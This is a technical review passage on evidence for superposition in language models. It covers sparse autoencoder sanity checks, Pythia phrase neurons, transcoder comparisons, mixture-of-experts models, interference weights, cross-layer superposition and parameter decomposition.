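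A wide dictionary can have many live latents even when there is no superposition. Suppose the features "this text is French" and "this text is about cooking" are stored at right angles in a plane, and each varies in strength between 0 and 1. Two latents would describe every resulting vector perfectly. But a dictionary with 100 latents could spread them over the quarter circle between the two axes, 0.9 degrees apart, and represent each vector with the nearest one. The error would never exceed 0.8% of the vector's length.

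A sparsity penalty on total activation would even encourage this. When both features have strength 1, a single latent halfway between them can represent both with an activation of 1.41, while two separate latents need a total of 2. All 100 latents would be alive, and each would have a sensible description, such as "mostly French, with a little cooking". Clamping a latent would push the text toward what its description says. The dictionary would therefore pass tests like those above even though there are only two features in two dimensions.

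Something like this happens in trained models. Shi and colleagues mention a counting task where the model's representation follows a curve in a few dimensions, which dictionary latents split into pieces. The eleven San Francisco latents could be a similar case. It's much harder to believe that latents for Rwanda, code errors and the Golden Gate Bridge are all slices of a few shared features. So superposition still looks like the more natural explanation for most of the dictionary, though the number of latents doesn't establish it.

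### Dictionaries held near random directions

The tests may also be too easy to pass. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) compared ordinary SAEs with restricted ones that could learn very little in some respect. The main experiments used the residual stream after layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with 26 layers and 2,304 residual dimensions. Each SAE had 73,728 latents, or 32 per dimension.

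One handicapped version, the frozen decoder, fixed each latent's write direction at its random starting value. The soft-frozen decoder let each direction move, but kept its cosine similarity with the starting direction at 0.8 or above. The frozen encoder instead fixed the latents' read directions, so training could adjust only their thresholds and write directions.

These are the results for one common type of SAE, with an average of 160 active latents per token:

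| Version | Variance explained | Probing accuracy, one latent | Causal editing score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The probing test predicts a concept, such as a review's sentiment, from the single most relevant latent. Guessing would score 0.50. The editing test copies latent values from one word to another, for example from "Tokyo" to "Paris", to change which country the model places Paris in without changing other facts about it. A separate test measured how well a written description predicts when a latent is active. The soft-frozen version scored 0.88 and the fully trained one 0.90.

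The soft-frozen SAE clearly comes close to fully trained SAEs, but "matches" is too strong for these baselines as a group. The paper's headline figures come from different handicapped versions. The frozen-decoder version scored 0.69 on probing, and the soft-frozen one scored 0.73 on editing. Across three layers in two models, fully trained SAEs did significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for editing. With only three training runs per version, the remaining comparisons don't show that the versions are equal.

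The editing score averages success at changing the intended fact with success at preserving the others, so an edit that did nothing would score about 0.5. The frozen decoder scored 0.55, which is barely better. At layer 19, even the fully trained SAE scored only 0.51, so the test can hardly distinguish good dictionaries from bad ones at that layer.

The soft-frozen constraint also leaves each latent considerable freedom. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point has a free component of length 0.6, since $0.8^2 + 0.6^2 = 1$. If training points all of that component at one feature, the latent has a cosine of about 0.6 with the feature, compared with a typical 0.02 for a random direction in 2,304 dimensions. Both decoder baselines also have a fully trained encoder, which determines when each latent is active, and the description and probing tests measure this activity. Freezing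 the encoder is a stricter test of interpretability, and only about 30% of the latents in that baseline scored above 0.7.

Even so, the scores are worryingly insensitive. When Korznikov and colleagues raised the required cosine similarity from 0.8 to 0.95, probing accuracy fell only from 0.66 to 0.64 and the editing score from 0.73 to 0.68. A good score is therefore poor evidence that latents match the model's features one for one. They present this as a critique of how people evaluate SAEs and explicitly not as a verdict against SAEs.

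They also tested SAEs on synthetic data where superposition was certain. They placed 3,200 random feature directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 features active at a time, and gave each SAE exactly 3,200 latents. When some features were much rarer than others, as in language, four SAE designs each explained about 71% of the variance. Three of them recovered only 7–9% of the features, and the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. The SAEs found the most common features and missed almost all of the rare ones.

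This setting is severe, since the typical interference is about $\sqrt{20/100}$, or 0.45. But the features could be found in principle. When all of them were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9%, while the other designs still recovered almost none. So a dictionary can miss features that are in superposition, as well as contain latents that don't correspond to features.

Templeton and colleagues compared their latents with neurons, not with a deliberately weakened dictionary, so we don't know how much of the latents' advantage would remain against such a dictionary. In a few cases, they did try a simpler way to find a direction for a concept, which was to subtract the activations on negative examples from those on positive examples. They couldn't interpret any of these directions from the text that activated them, and most failed to steer the model as expected, even where the latents succeeded.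 This suggests that the trained latents are better than arbitrary directions, at least when there are very few examples.

### Comparing different models

If two models store the same features in superposition but along different overlapping directions, their raw activations should look less alike than their features do. Liu, Issa and colleagues (2026) tested this on pretrained vision encoders in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition*. In most cases, one model's SAE latents predicted the other model's activations better than the first model's raw activations did, which they describe as consistent with superposition.

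I would put little weight on this for language models, and not only because the models were for vision.

Liu and colleagues trained the two models' dictionaries jointly, partly to reconstruct each model's activations from the other model's latents. They also used twice as many latents as dimensions. The latents therefore had an advantage over the raw activations whether or not the features were in superposition.

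### What a decisive test would need

Shi and colleagues point out that successful probes and steering vectors can be evidence of a linear representation without establishing superposition, because the directions could all be orthogonal.

Even 1,000 directions that work for steering and probing in a 768-dimensional residual stream wouldn't prove superposition, because some could be combinations of the same features. In the plane with French and cooking as its axes, for example, the diagonal steers text towards French cooking and works fairly well as a probe for such text, even though the plane has only two features.

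A better test would use more than 768 properties, none of which is a weighted sum of the others. If each property is read along a fixed direction in 768 dimensions, at least one reading must be a weighted sum of the others, so some readings must contain interference. If a threshold on each reading still recovered every property accurately, the stream would be storing more properties than it has dimensions.

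To show that the model also uses these properties, a researcher would have to change each one while holding the others fixed, and compare the effect on the model's predictions with that of random edits of the same size.

Recent work contains parts of such a test. Shi and colleagues describe a 2025 study in which Makelov and colleagues examined a task where GPT-2 small has to complete a sentence with the right name. Earlier research had identified the relevant attributes, so Makelov and colleagues could build a dictionary with a known direction for each attribute value. They tested whether these directions were enough to preserve the model's behaviour, whether removing them destroyed it, and whether editing two of them had the same effect as swapping in activations from another sentence. These are the right kind of interventions, but they cover a single task and were meant to provide a reference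 for judging SAEs.

Another approach is to look for interference directly. Shi and colleagues also describe experiments by Stevinson and colleagues (2026) on adversarial attacks, which are small changes to an input that make a network give the wrong answer. In small synthetic networks, the attacks closely matched the direction predicted from the overlaps between class directions, with cosines of 0.92 to 0.97. When the network had as many dimensions as classes, it learned orthogonal directions, and all 1,000 attempted attacks failed. The evidence from larger vision models was only correlational.

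An equivalent experiment on a language model would activate several features whose directions overlap with that of an absent feature. If the residual stream is in superposition, the model should start to behave as if the absent feature were present once the combined overlap passes the threshold of the component that reads that feature.

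## Evidence for superposition among MLP neurons

Most neurons in language models are hard to interpret. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* reports that GPT-4 wrote short explanations for the 307,000 neurons of a large GPT-2 model, but the explanations captured more than half of the variance in a neuron's activations for only 5,203 neurons, or under 2%. Superposition could explain this, but so could other causes, such as the rotated features in the French and cooking example.

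Proving superposition requires showing that a layer represents more features than it has neurons. Nobody seems to have counted that many features in a real language model, and the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still calls superposition in large language models a hypothesis. The evidence is therefore indirect, and some of it is much stronger than the rest.

### Two-word phrases in Pythia

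Gurnee and colleagues believe they found the first example of neuron superposition in a real language model. They studied seven Pythia models from the research group EleutherAI, which have 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and 12,288 to 524,288 neurons. They used $k$-sparse probes to search for over 100 features, such as parts of speech, programming languages and the occupations of people in the text.

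Early layers looked like a good place to find superposition. "Social security" means something different from "social" and "security", but the model receives it as two tokens, so some layer has to combine them. There are far more common phrases than neurons, and these phrases are easy to superpose because they are mutually exclusive features.

The researchers chose 21 such phrases and built a set of short text snippets for each. One in five snippets ended with the phrase, and the others ended with only one of its two words in place. A neuron that detects only the word "security" would do badly on this test.

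Many single neurons did almost perfectly, but on a wider range of text they also fired on a huge variety of unrelated phrases. One neuron in the smallest model responded to both "prime factors" and "International Coven". Across 10 billion tokens, 16 of its 20 strongest activations were in the middle of German words beginning with "Schönhe", so someone who looked only at its strongest activations would probably have called it a German neuron.

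Some neurons appear polysemantic only because they respond to a word with more than one meaning. A neuron that fires for both a river bank and a financial bank, for example, may just be responding to the word "bank". *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) found that most neurons shared between two senses of a word are responding to the word itself, so standard measures overstate superposition. But a shared word can't explain a neuron that fires on both "prime factors" and "International Coven", which have no words in common.

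Even if each neuron responds to many phrases, a model could identify a phrase by combining several neurons. Gurnee and colleagues found three neurons in the same layer that all fire on "social security" and mostly stay inactive when only one of the two words is present. Each also fires on unrelated text, sometimes more strongly than on "social security". But the sum of their activations separates "social security" almost perfectly from every other token combination the researchers observed.

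To see why adding helps, suppose three neurons each have an activation of 2 on "social security", and an unrelated phrase activates one of them at 5 and leaves the others at 0. No threshold on that neuron can pick out "social security", but a threshold of 5.5 on the sum can, because the activations sum to 6 on "social security" and 5 on the other phrase. The random-subset layers of Hänni and colleagues work in much the same way.

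The mechanism is what we would expect from superposition, but the experiment doesn't show that there are more features than neurons. It covers only 21 phrases, while each layer of the 1-billion-parameter model has 8,192 neurons. Gurnee and colleagues support the larger claim with a plausible argument, but not with a measurement of any layer. They argue that GPT-3 can probably recognise more people than it has neurons (roughly five million), and that recognising a name that spans several tokens requires a nonlinearity.

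Even random layers make many combinations of their inputs readable, so repeating the test on a model with shuffled weights would also be useful.

### Weights, biases and random directions

Two further findings support the phrase result. The first is a pattern in the weights. Suppose $n$ mutually exclusive features are evenly spaced around a circle, and each has a reader that takes a dot product, adds a bias and applies a ReLU. For every reading to be exactly 0 or 1, the squared length $\alpha^2$ of the directions and the bias $b$ must satisfy

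$$\alpha^2\Big(1-\cos\frac{2\pi}{n}\Big) = 1, \qquad b = -\alpha^2\cos\frac{2\pi}{n}.$$

For five features, this gives the pentagon, with a squared length of 1.45 and a bias of −0.45. For ten features the values are 5.24 and −4.24, and for a hundred they are about 507 and −506. Tighter packing therefore requires larger weights and more negative biases. When Gurnee and colleagues multiplied each neuron's input weight norm by its bias, roughly the first quarter of the layers stood out for combining large input weights with negative biases.

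However, this calculation has one reader for each feature, so it describes superposition in the residual stream. Large weights and negative biases in early neurons could mean that features are in superposition in the stream they read from, even if the neurons themselves don't share features. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge this and call the pattern suggestive. They think the two kinds of superposition may well occur together, but something else could have produced these weights.

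The second finding concerns whether the neurons look polysemantic only because the features lie along rotated axes. If the rotation were arbitrary, a neuron would predict a phrase no better than a random combination of neurons. Gurnee and colleagues compared the 50 best neurons with the 50 best random combinations in four early layers of the 1-billion-parameter model, and the neurons predicted the phrases better. Typically, one to five neurons stood out from the rest.

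This is good evidence against an arbitrary rotation, but a milder kind of mixing could pass the same test. In the French and cooking example, each neuron has a cosine of 0.71 with each of the two features. A random direction in a layer of 8,192 neurons typically has a cosine of about 0.01 with any feature. A layer of 4,096 such pairs of neurons would therefore easily beat random directions, although it would have exactly as many features as neurons. The comparison shows that each phrase relies on a few neurons. Superposition doesn't require this, and other arrangements can also produce it.

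### Neurons with a single meaning

Gurnee and colleagues also found neurons that seem to have only one meaning. They looked for neurons that represent context features, which describe a whole passage, such as "this text is French". Such a feature helps to predict nearly every token in the passage, so it may be useful enough to get its own neuron. It also builds up from many small clues, which makes it hard to separate from interference.

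Averaging each neuron's activations over a passage revealed neurons, mostly in middle layers, that respond almost exclusively to French, to US patent documents or to code in the programming language Go. One neuron, for example, fires on the keyword "return" only in Go code, although many programming languages use that keyword.

To test whether the models use these neurons, the researchers fixed one French neuron at zero and measured the loss. The loss on French text rose by 8% on average in the 70-million-parameter model, but by only 0.2% in the 6.9-billion-parameter model. The loss on text in other contexts barely changed. The larger model has about 43 times as many neurons, so several French neurons may share the same function, but removing only one isn't enough to confirm this.

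The ablation is stronger evidence that the French neuron has a role in French than that it has a single meaning. The neuron also fires on French names in non-French text, and many code neurons stop firing inside comments. A second meaning could be too rare to show up in a random sample. Titles of scientific papers accounted for less than half of the activations of one neuron that had looked like an excellent detector for them. The rest were on section titles, a related meaning that the probe's summary scores did not show.

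The Pythia results suggest that features share neurons heavily in early layers, while some have dedicated neurons in the middle layers. This fits the toy models in which the most important features had dedicated neurons and the others shared. Larger models don't simply have more dedicated neurons, though. Phrases and parts of speech used about as many neurons at every size, while some broad features seem to split. For example, a feature for text in capitals might be replaced by separate neurons for abbreviations, constants in code and shouting.

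It is less clear that features share neurons because a layer has too few of them. Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023), in *Neurons in Large Language Models*, studied Meta's OPT models, which have 125 million to 66 billion parameters. Many neurons in early layers detected specific tokens or short phrases, but in some layers of the largest model, more than 70% of the neurons never activated on a large and varied collection of text.

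It is unclear why features would share neurons when most neurons are idle. Some idle neurons may respond to things too rare to appear in the sample, and others may have stopped learning, since a ReLU that never activates receives no training signal. Either way, comparing the number of possible features with the number of neurons is a poor guide to how much features share neurons in a particular layer.

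### A dictionary for 512 neurons

In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) trained sparse autoencoders, instead of probes, on the neuron activations of a one-layer transformer. The transformer's MLP has 512 neurons, and the autoencoders had between 512 and 131,072 latents. Most of the analysis used an autoencoder with 4,096 latents, of which about 3,600, or about seven per neuron, were active often enough to study.

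One latent responds to Arabic script. Arabic makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens that activate this latent, and 98% of those that activate it strongly. Removing the latent makes the model worse at predicting Arabic text. No neuron does anything similar. The latent's direction has sizeable coefficients on 27 neurons, and the neuron whose activity tracks the latent best responds to a mixture of non-English languages. That neuron is also the best match for a Hebrew latent. Arabic and Hebrew scripts rarely appear together, which makes them good candidates for sharing neurons.

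The researchers chose these examples because they were easy to check, so they also compared latents and neurons more broadly. One of them rated 162 latents and neurons without knowing which was which. The ratings covered examples from the whole range of activation strengths, and a score above 8 meant fairly interpretable. The median was 12 for latents and 0 for neurons, where 0 meant that the rater couldn't form a hypothesis.

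Claude then used written explanations of what activates each unit to guess which next tokens the unit makes more likely. It was right 74% of the time for latents and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for random guessing. This is useful evidence because the autoencoder is trained on activations without information about how they affect the model's predictions.

Bricken and colleagues tested whether these latents reflected patterns in the text instead of anything the model had learned. They shuffled the entries of every weight matrix and trained another dictionary. Many of its latents responded to a single token, and the researchers couldn't make much sense of the others. The original latents were therefore not just a product of the text.

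Together, these results are strong evidence that latents described this layer better than neurons did. They are weaker evidence for superposition, because a wide dictionary could also look cleaner than the neurons if the layer had only 512 features that didn't line up with individual neurons, and the dictionary split those features into fragments. The 4,096-latent dictionary recovered 79% of the MLP's contribution to reducing the loss, and the largest dictionary recovered 94.5%, but splitting features into finer fragments would also improve the reconstruction.

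Bricken and colleagues also showed that language models can have an incentive for polysemantic neurons even without superposition. Suppose one neuron can only be on or off, and the input contains one of four equally common features, A, B, C or D, each followed by its own next token. If the neuron fires only for A, the model predicts A's token perfectly and has to guess among three tokens the rest of the time. If it fires for both A and B, the model always has to guess between two. The average losses are

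$$\tfrac14\cdot 0+\tfrac34\ln 3\approx 0.82 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \ln 2\approx 0.69,$$

so the polysemantic neuron is better. In line with this, when the researchers trained models with only one active neuron at a time, which rules out superposition, the neurons were still not cleanly interpretable.

### A larger phrase test

Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, extended the phrase test to newer models and 1,500 two-word phrases from web text. They compared neurons with the latents of transcoders, which predict an MLP's output from its input. A neuron in these models can be strongly positive or negative, so they counted each sign as a separate unit. For each phrase, they picked the single unit in the first six layers that best distinguished the phrase from text containing only one of its words.

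They measured this with the AUC, the probability that a random snippet with the phrase scores higher than a random snippet without it. In the first layer of Gemma 3 4B, the average AUC was 0.89 for one neuron and 0.99 for either one latent or eight neurons together. So the information is usually spread across several neurons, as Gurnee and colleagues had found in Pythia.

Shabalin and Piotrowski then checked whether the phrase appeared in the chosen unit's single strongest example from a large sample of web text.

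| Model | Units | Phrase in the strongest example |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | Neurons | 0.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | Transcoder latents | 75.6% |
| Qwen 3 4B | Neurons | 0.6% |
| Qwen 3 4B | Latents, plain transcoder | 2.6% |
| Qwen 3 4B | Latents, Matryoshka transcoder | 21.7% |
| Gemma 4 26B-A4B | Neurons in routed experts | 20.1% |

This is a strict test for a shared neuron. If a neuron helps represent 200 phrases, only one of them can be in its strongest example, so it will fail for the other 199. The scores near zero therefore show that ordinary neurons are not dedicated to these phrases, but the neurons may still help represent them.

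The latents' scores are harder to interpret. The two Qwen transcoders have similar AUCs, but one scores eight times as high as the other. The Matryoshka version is trained so that smaller portions of its dictionary also work on their own. Since both transcoders describe the same model, a difference this large can't reflect a property of the model.

A transcoder might detect phrases that the MLP doesn't represent. Attention can copy information about the previous word into the residual stream before the MLP reads it. A transcoder latent can then compute the AND of "the previous word is social" and "this word is security" itself. Training would favour such a latent if one active latent for the phrase incurred a smaller penalty than two for its words, even if the MLP's output for the phrase were just the sum of its outputs for the two words. Shabalin and Piotrowski are uncertain how far the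 model represents the phrases that transcoders find. One could check this directly by testing whether the MLP's output on "social security" differs from the sum of its outputs for the separate words.

### More neurons, less sharing?

The last row of the table comes from Gemma 4 26B-A4B, a mixture-of-experts model, which replaces the single large MLP in each layer with many small ones called experts. A router sends each token to 8 of 128 experts, and one more expert processes every token. The routed experts have 704 neurons each, for a total of 90,112 per layer, compared with 10,240 in Gemma 3 4B.

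If features share neurons because neurons are scarce, having nine times as many should reduce the sharing. The score of 20.1% fits this prediction, since it is far above the scores of the two dense models. But the test may also be easier for these neurons, because each one processes on average only a sixteenth of the tokens, so fewer unrelated phrases could produce its strongest activation.

Other work on mixture-of-experts models supports this conclusion. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) found that single-neuron probes were often nearly perfect on experts but performed poorly on dense models. *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* (2025) reports less superposition in mixture-of-experts models than in dense models with the same number of active and total parameters, so model size alone probably doesn't explain the difference. Still, a feature that one neuron can predict may share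 that neuron with other features, as the first Pythia probes showed.

### Strong and weak activations

The blind ratings in *Towards Monosemanticity* covered the whole range of activations, and neurons scored very poorly. They do much better on their strongest activations alone. Shabalin and Piotrowski tested this in layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B by showing Claude Haiku 4.5 ten text excerpts that activate one unit and ten that activate another. Claude then had to decide which of the two units a further excerpt activated.

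Neurons scored about as well as transcoder latents when all the excerpts came from the strongest activations, but their scores fell noticeably further than the latents' when the excerpts came from across the full range of activations. The toy networks of Elhage and colleagues had neurons like this, with a large weight for one feature and small weights for others.

Those neurons could have a few meanings each at the top and still get the good score there. Suppose a neuron has three equally common meanings. The chance that at least one of ten excerpts shares the extra excerpt's meaning is $1-(2/3)^{10}$, or 98%, so the judge could usually match the extra excerpt. With 50 equally common meanings, the chance would be only 18%. The test therefore detects neurons with many meanings better than neurons with a few.

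Shabalin and Piotrowski also grouped the activations of each of 50 random neurons by which other neurons were active at the same time. Given examples from two groups of the same neuron, Claude Sonnet 4.6 assigned a new example to the right group 93% of the time. The groups are clearly different, but they can still be related. Gurnee and colleagues give the example of a neuron for cutlery, which would have distinct groups for knives, forks and spoons. They call this neuron faceted instead of polysemantic, and admit that the boundary between the two is subjective.

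### Three neurons for "red"

Shabalin and Piotrowski also provide the clearest case of neurons combining in a newer model. When they asked Gemma 3 4B to translate the Russian word красное, the model correctly predicted "red". Three neurons in layer 22 fired on the Russian word, and none was specific to red. The first also responds to "transparent", the second to colour words in general, and the third to similar-sounding words such as "ted" and "teddy". Ablations suggested that the first two together push the model towards "red".

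One transcoder had two latents that responded only to "red" in their strongest examples and didn't closely match any single neuron. Their write directions were roughly weighted sums of a few neurons' write directions. For one latent, the write direction had a cosine similarity of 0.73 with that of the best single neuron and 0.85 with a combination of four neurons. But in the relevant part of another transcoder, from Google's Gemma Scope release, the only latents related to these neurons each matched one of them. Whether separate "red" latents appear therefore depends on which transcoder we use, and Shabalin and Piotrowski describe the evidence for superposition as weak.

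Another explanation is composition, in which several neurons, each with its own meaning, combine to describe one thing. Olah (2023) explains the difference in *Distributed Representations*, using the neuroscientist Simon Thorpe's examples of coloured shapes. Four colours and four shapes make 16 possible objects. In composition, a layer could represent these with eight neurons, one for each colour and each shape, and activate two at a time. A layer could instead give each object its own pattern across four neurons, as a computer does with four bits. Olah calls this superposition, with the 16 objects as the features.

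In both codes, identifying a red square takes several neurons, so a single-neuron probe would do badly and a probe with more neurons would do well. But the first code has eight features on eight neurons, and each neuron is easy to understand. So even if a probe improves with more neurons, that alone is not evidence of superposition.

The pattern of activity can sometimes show whether a feature spread over several neurons is in superposition or just combines other features. Gurnee and colleagues found separate neurons for different sports, so a probe for athletes needs several of them. Usually only one of these neurons fires for any given athlete, which shows that "athlete" is a union of narrower features. The two cases are harder to distinguish when the neurons fire together. A living female soccer player could activate one neuron for living people, one for women and one for soccer, but three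 neurons in superposition would also be active together.

The "red" neurons have this problem. A simplified version of their responses looks like this:

| Word | First neuron | Second neuron | Third neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| "red" | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| "transparent" | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Another colour | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| "teddy" | 0 | 0 | 1 |

We could count four features on three neurons, which would be superposition. The pattern for "red" is the sum of the other three, but those three never occur on the same token, so there would be no confusion. Or we could count three features, one for each neuron, and "red" would be the word that has all three. The second neuron fits this account well, since red is a colour, and the third plausibly does too. It's less obvious what single property "red" and "transparent" share.

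Composition is a much less natural explanation for the "social security" neurons. Their other triggers have no apparent theme, so it is hard to see which three properties would combine to make that phrase. This older result is therefore still the better example of neuron superposition.

Interventions on single neurons could help distinguish composition from superposition in cases like "red". Under composition, the second neuron has a meaning of its own, so activating it alone should make colour words in general more likely. If "red" is in superposition, later layers should largely filter out a lone activation as interference and respond to "red" only when enough of its neurons are active together.

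## What an explanation must recover in each case

A model that uses both kinds of superposition poses two different problems for anyone who wants to explain it.

| | Residual stream | MLP layer |
|---|---|---|
| What the architecture provides | No meaningful axes | One axis per neuron |
| What a researcher has to find | The feature directions | Which neurons work together, and what function they compute |
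| How features combine | Their contributions add | The effect of one can depend on the others |

### Directions in the residual stream

Once a researcher has the right directions in the residual stream, the rest of the explanation is fairly easy. Every block adds its output to the stream, so the stream's projection onto any direction is exactly the sum of contributions from the embedding, the attention heads, the neurons and the biases.

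Finding the directions is hard because they overlap. Finding one, projecting it out of the activations, and looking for the next in what remains can't recover them all when there are more features than dimensions, because each projection removes one dimension. After 768 removals, nothing remains of GPT-2 small's residual stream, even if it stores 10,000 features. In the plane with three features at 120 degrees, removing any two also removes the third.

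Each removal also damages the remaining features. Suppose $d_1$ and $d_2$ have an overlap of 0.6, and both features are active at strength 1. The reading along $d_1$ is 1.6. Subtracting $1.6\,d_1$ leaves $d_2 - 0.6\,d_1$, which gives a reading of 0.64 along $d_2$. Working one direction at a time therefore gives strengths of 1.6 and 0.64. Someone who knows both directions can instead solve

$$f_1 + 0.6f_2 = 1.6, \qquad 0.6f_1 + f_2 = 1.6,$$

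and get the correct answer of 1 and 1. The same problem affects ablations. Projecting out $d_1$ to see what the first feature does also removes 36% of the second feature's contribution along its own direction.

Shi and colleagues describe a benchmark by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso with 16,384 known feature directions in 768 dimensions. It tested sparse autoencoders whose encoders use matching pursuit, a standard method that picks directions one at a time. These autoencoders reconstructed the activations well but scored poorly on finding the features, because they used the overlaps between directions to improve reconstruction.

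### Functions in an MLP

In an MLP, a list of directions describes the layer's activations but not how the layer computed them. For example, a dictionary trained on the activations of the layer that computes six ANDs on four neurons could find a direction for each pair of features, such as (1, 1, 0, 0) for AB.

Now imagine another layer that only copies. Earlier blocks have already written the six ANDs to the residual stream, and each neuron adds up three of them:

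$$n_1 = \text{ReLU}(AB + AC + BC),$$

and similarly for the other three neurons. As long as at most two of the features A, B, C and D are active, both layers have exactly the same activations, so a dictionary can't distinguish them. The difference appears only with three or more active features. When A, B and C are active, $n_1$ is 2 in the layer that computes the ANDs and 3 in the layer that copies them. To tell the layers apart, a researcher has to look at the input weights, or at inputs where more features are active.

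Measuring how strongly one feature influences another doesn't solve this either. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun et al., 2026) distinguishes an attribution graph, which records the strength of such influences on a given input, from a computational graph, which would also contain the functions. An attribution graph alone isn't enough to calculate a model's output. For example, a neuron that computes $\text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1)$ implements an AND, but $x_1 + x_2 - 1$ without the ReLU doesn't. When both features are active, a small change in either input changes the output by the same amount with or without the ReLU, so gradient-based attributions on this input would be identical for the two functions.

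### Interference weights

Even if a researcher found all the right features, superposition would still make it hard to read the connections between them off the model's weights.

Olah and colleagues explain the problem using the one-layer transformer from *Towards Monosemanticity*. A latent $i$ has a write direction $d_i$ in the space of 512 neurons. The output weights $W_{out}$ map this direction into the MLP output, which reaches the output head through the residual stream. If $u_t$ is the head's row for token $t$, then apart from the final normalisation, one unit of the latent changes that token's score by

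$$v_{ti} = u_t \cdot (W_{out}\,d_i).$$

This number is a virtual weight. It includes the effects of overlap from both steps, because the latents share neurons and then share residual stream dimensions.

Suppose a latent should make only one token more likely, and the model writes the unit vector in that token's direction to a 768-dimensional stream. The virtual weight to the intended token is 1. The weight to any other token is the overlap between the two tokens' directions. With 50,000 random directions, about 280 of these unintended weights are larger than 0.1 in absolute value. They are interference weights, which don't help with the task. If the latent was also supposed to raise a second token's score by 0.1, that weight would be hard to find among them.

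Olah and colleagues demonstrated this with the ReLU output model, which they treated as a circuit that should copy each feature to itself, ideally with a weight of 1 to itself and 0 to every other feature. The effective weights are the entries of $W^TW$. With 100 features in 20 dimensions, the 9,900 off-diagonal entries are interference. When they trained two such networks from different random starts, the real weights, which lie on the diagonal, were clearly positive in both, but the interference weights in one were unrelated to those in the other. *Towards Monosemanticity* had shown a similar pattern in a comparison of two language models.

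Researchers can't always separate real weights from interference by ignoring small weights. In the language model, a latent for base64, a way of writing binary data as text, had apparently real weights that overlapped in size with the interference. Olah and colleagues reproduced this overlap in a toy model with 128 features in 16 dimensions and a more complicated set of intended connections. They had to search for suitable settings, and the full pattern didn't survive training to convergence. The toy model therefore shows that the problem can occur, but not how common it is.

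Two main proposed definitions distinguish real virtual weights from interference. The first compares each virtual weight with the weight it would have in a model that had room for every feature, and counts the discrepancy as interference. The second counts a virtual weight as real if setting it alone to zero makes the loss noticeably worse.

Both take too much computation to apply to every weight in a large model, since ten million features have 100 trillion possible connections. Signs that a weight is real that take less computation to check include its size, its average effect, and how often it has an effect. In toy tests, these heuristics looked considerably better when Olah and colleagues scored them by the loss that the selected weights accounted for, rather than by the number of real weights found. This suggests that the weights the heuristics miss tend to matter less.

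Interference weights are still part of the model, and Olah and colleagues mention the hypothesis that these weights are one cause of adversarial examples. Someone who studies robustness therefore can't discard them. Olah and colleagues suggest that alignment researchers probably can, but they say this idea needs serious scrutiny and that they have low confidence in all of their note's claims.

Studying one input at a time avoids much of the problem, because inactive features contribute nothing. If 20 features are active, only the weights from those 20 can affect the result. This was a major reason for Anthropic's work on attribution graphs. But each graph explains the model's behaviour on only one input, and combining many graphs into a general account brings the problem back.

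### Computation across several layers

So far, each function has had all its neurons in one layer. But the residual stream adds up the outputs of every layer, so a model could also split a function's neurons across layers.

Suppose we put $n_1$ and $n_3$ from the four-neuron example in layer 5, and $n_2$ and $n_4$ in layer 6. Features A, B, C and D stay in the residual stream, and the neurons write along other directions, so layer 5 doesn't change what layer 6 reads.

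| Active features | Layer 5: $n_1, n_3$ | Layer 6: $n_2, n_4$ |
|---|---|---|
| A, B | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| A, C | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| A, D | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| B, C | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| B, D | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |
| C, D | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |

This is cross-layer superposition. Someone who studies only layer 5 can't tell AB from BC and sees no activity for BD, and someone who studies only layer 6 has the same trouble with other pairs. But the six patterns across both layers are all different, and a readout of the stream after layer 6 works exactly as before. In this example, an analysis of the residual stream at the right depth would still find the resulting features, even though a single-layer analysis of the neurons misses the computation.

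Lindsey and colleagues (2024) discuss cross-layer superposition in the Transformer Circuits Thread and introduce the crosscoder, a sparse dictionary that covers several layers at once. Many of the crosscoder's latents had substantial write directions in most layers. Shi and colleagues explain that this is consistent with several layers building a feature together, but also with one layer creating it and later layers strengthening it. A feature can also appear in many layers just because nothing has removed it from the residual stream.

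The evidence looks weaker after *fmxcoders* (2026), which reports that the write directions of a standard crosscoder latent have similar lengths across layers, but that only one or two layers effectively drive its activation. The paper treats this as a failure of crosscoders to recover features that do span layers. The result also shows that write directions spread across many layers are poor evidence of joint computation.

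Tools that cover several layers can also hide steps that the model performs in sequence. Shi and colleagues mention a seven-step chain that a cross-layer transcoder replaced with latents in the first layer. *Cross-Layer Transcoders Are Incentivized to Learn Unfaithful Circuits* argues that training encourages this kind of mistake and presents evidence of it from real language models.

### Decomposing weights instead of activations

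Parameter decomposition is a way of looking for a model's mechanisms in its weights. The motivation, as Christensen and Riggs (2025) describe it in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, is that if gradient descent writes mechanisms into the weights, it makes sense to look for them there. Dan Braun and colleagues published an early version in 2025, in the same paper as the compressed-computation task. Their method splits a network's weights into components that add up to the original weights, with only a few needed on any one input.

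A cheaper successor splits each weight matrix into simple pieces called subcomponents:

$$W \approx \sum_c u_c v_c^{T}.$$

Each subcomponent reads one direction, $v_c$, and writes one direction, $u_c$. Individual neurons provide one such split of an MLP's weights, but subcomponents don't have to correspond to neurons. A matrix can also have more subcomponents than it has rows or columns, which allows for mechanisms that work on features in superposition.

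Bushnaq and colleagues extended this to a full language model with a method called VPD. A second network estimates how necessary each subcomponent is for each token. Removing any combination of unnecessary subcomponents, fully or partly, should leave the output almost unchanged. During training, an adversary searches for the combination of removals that changes the output most.

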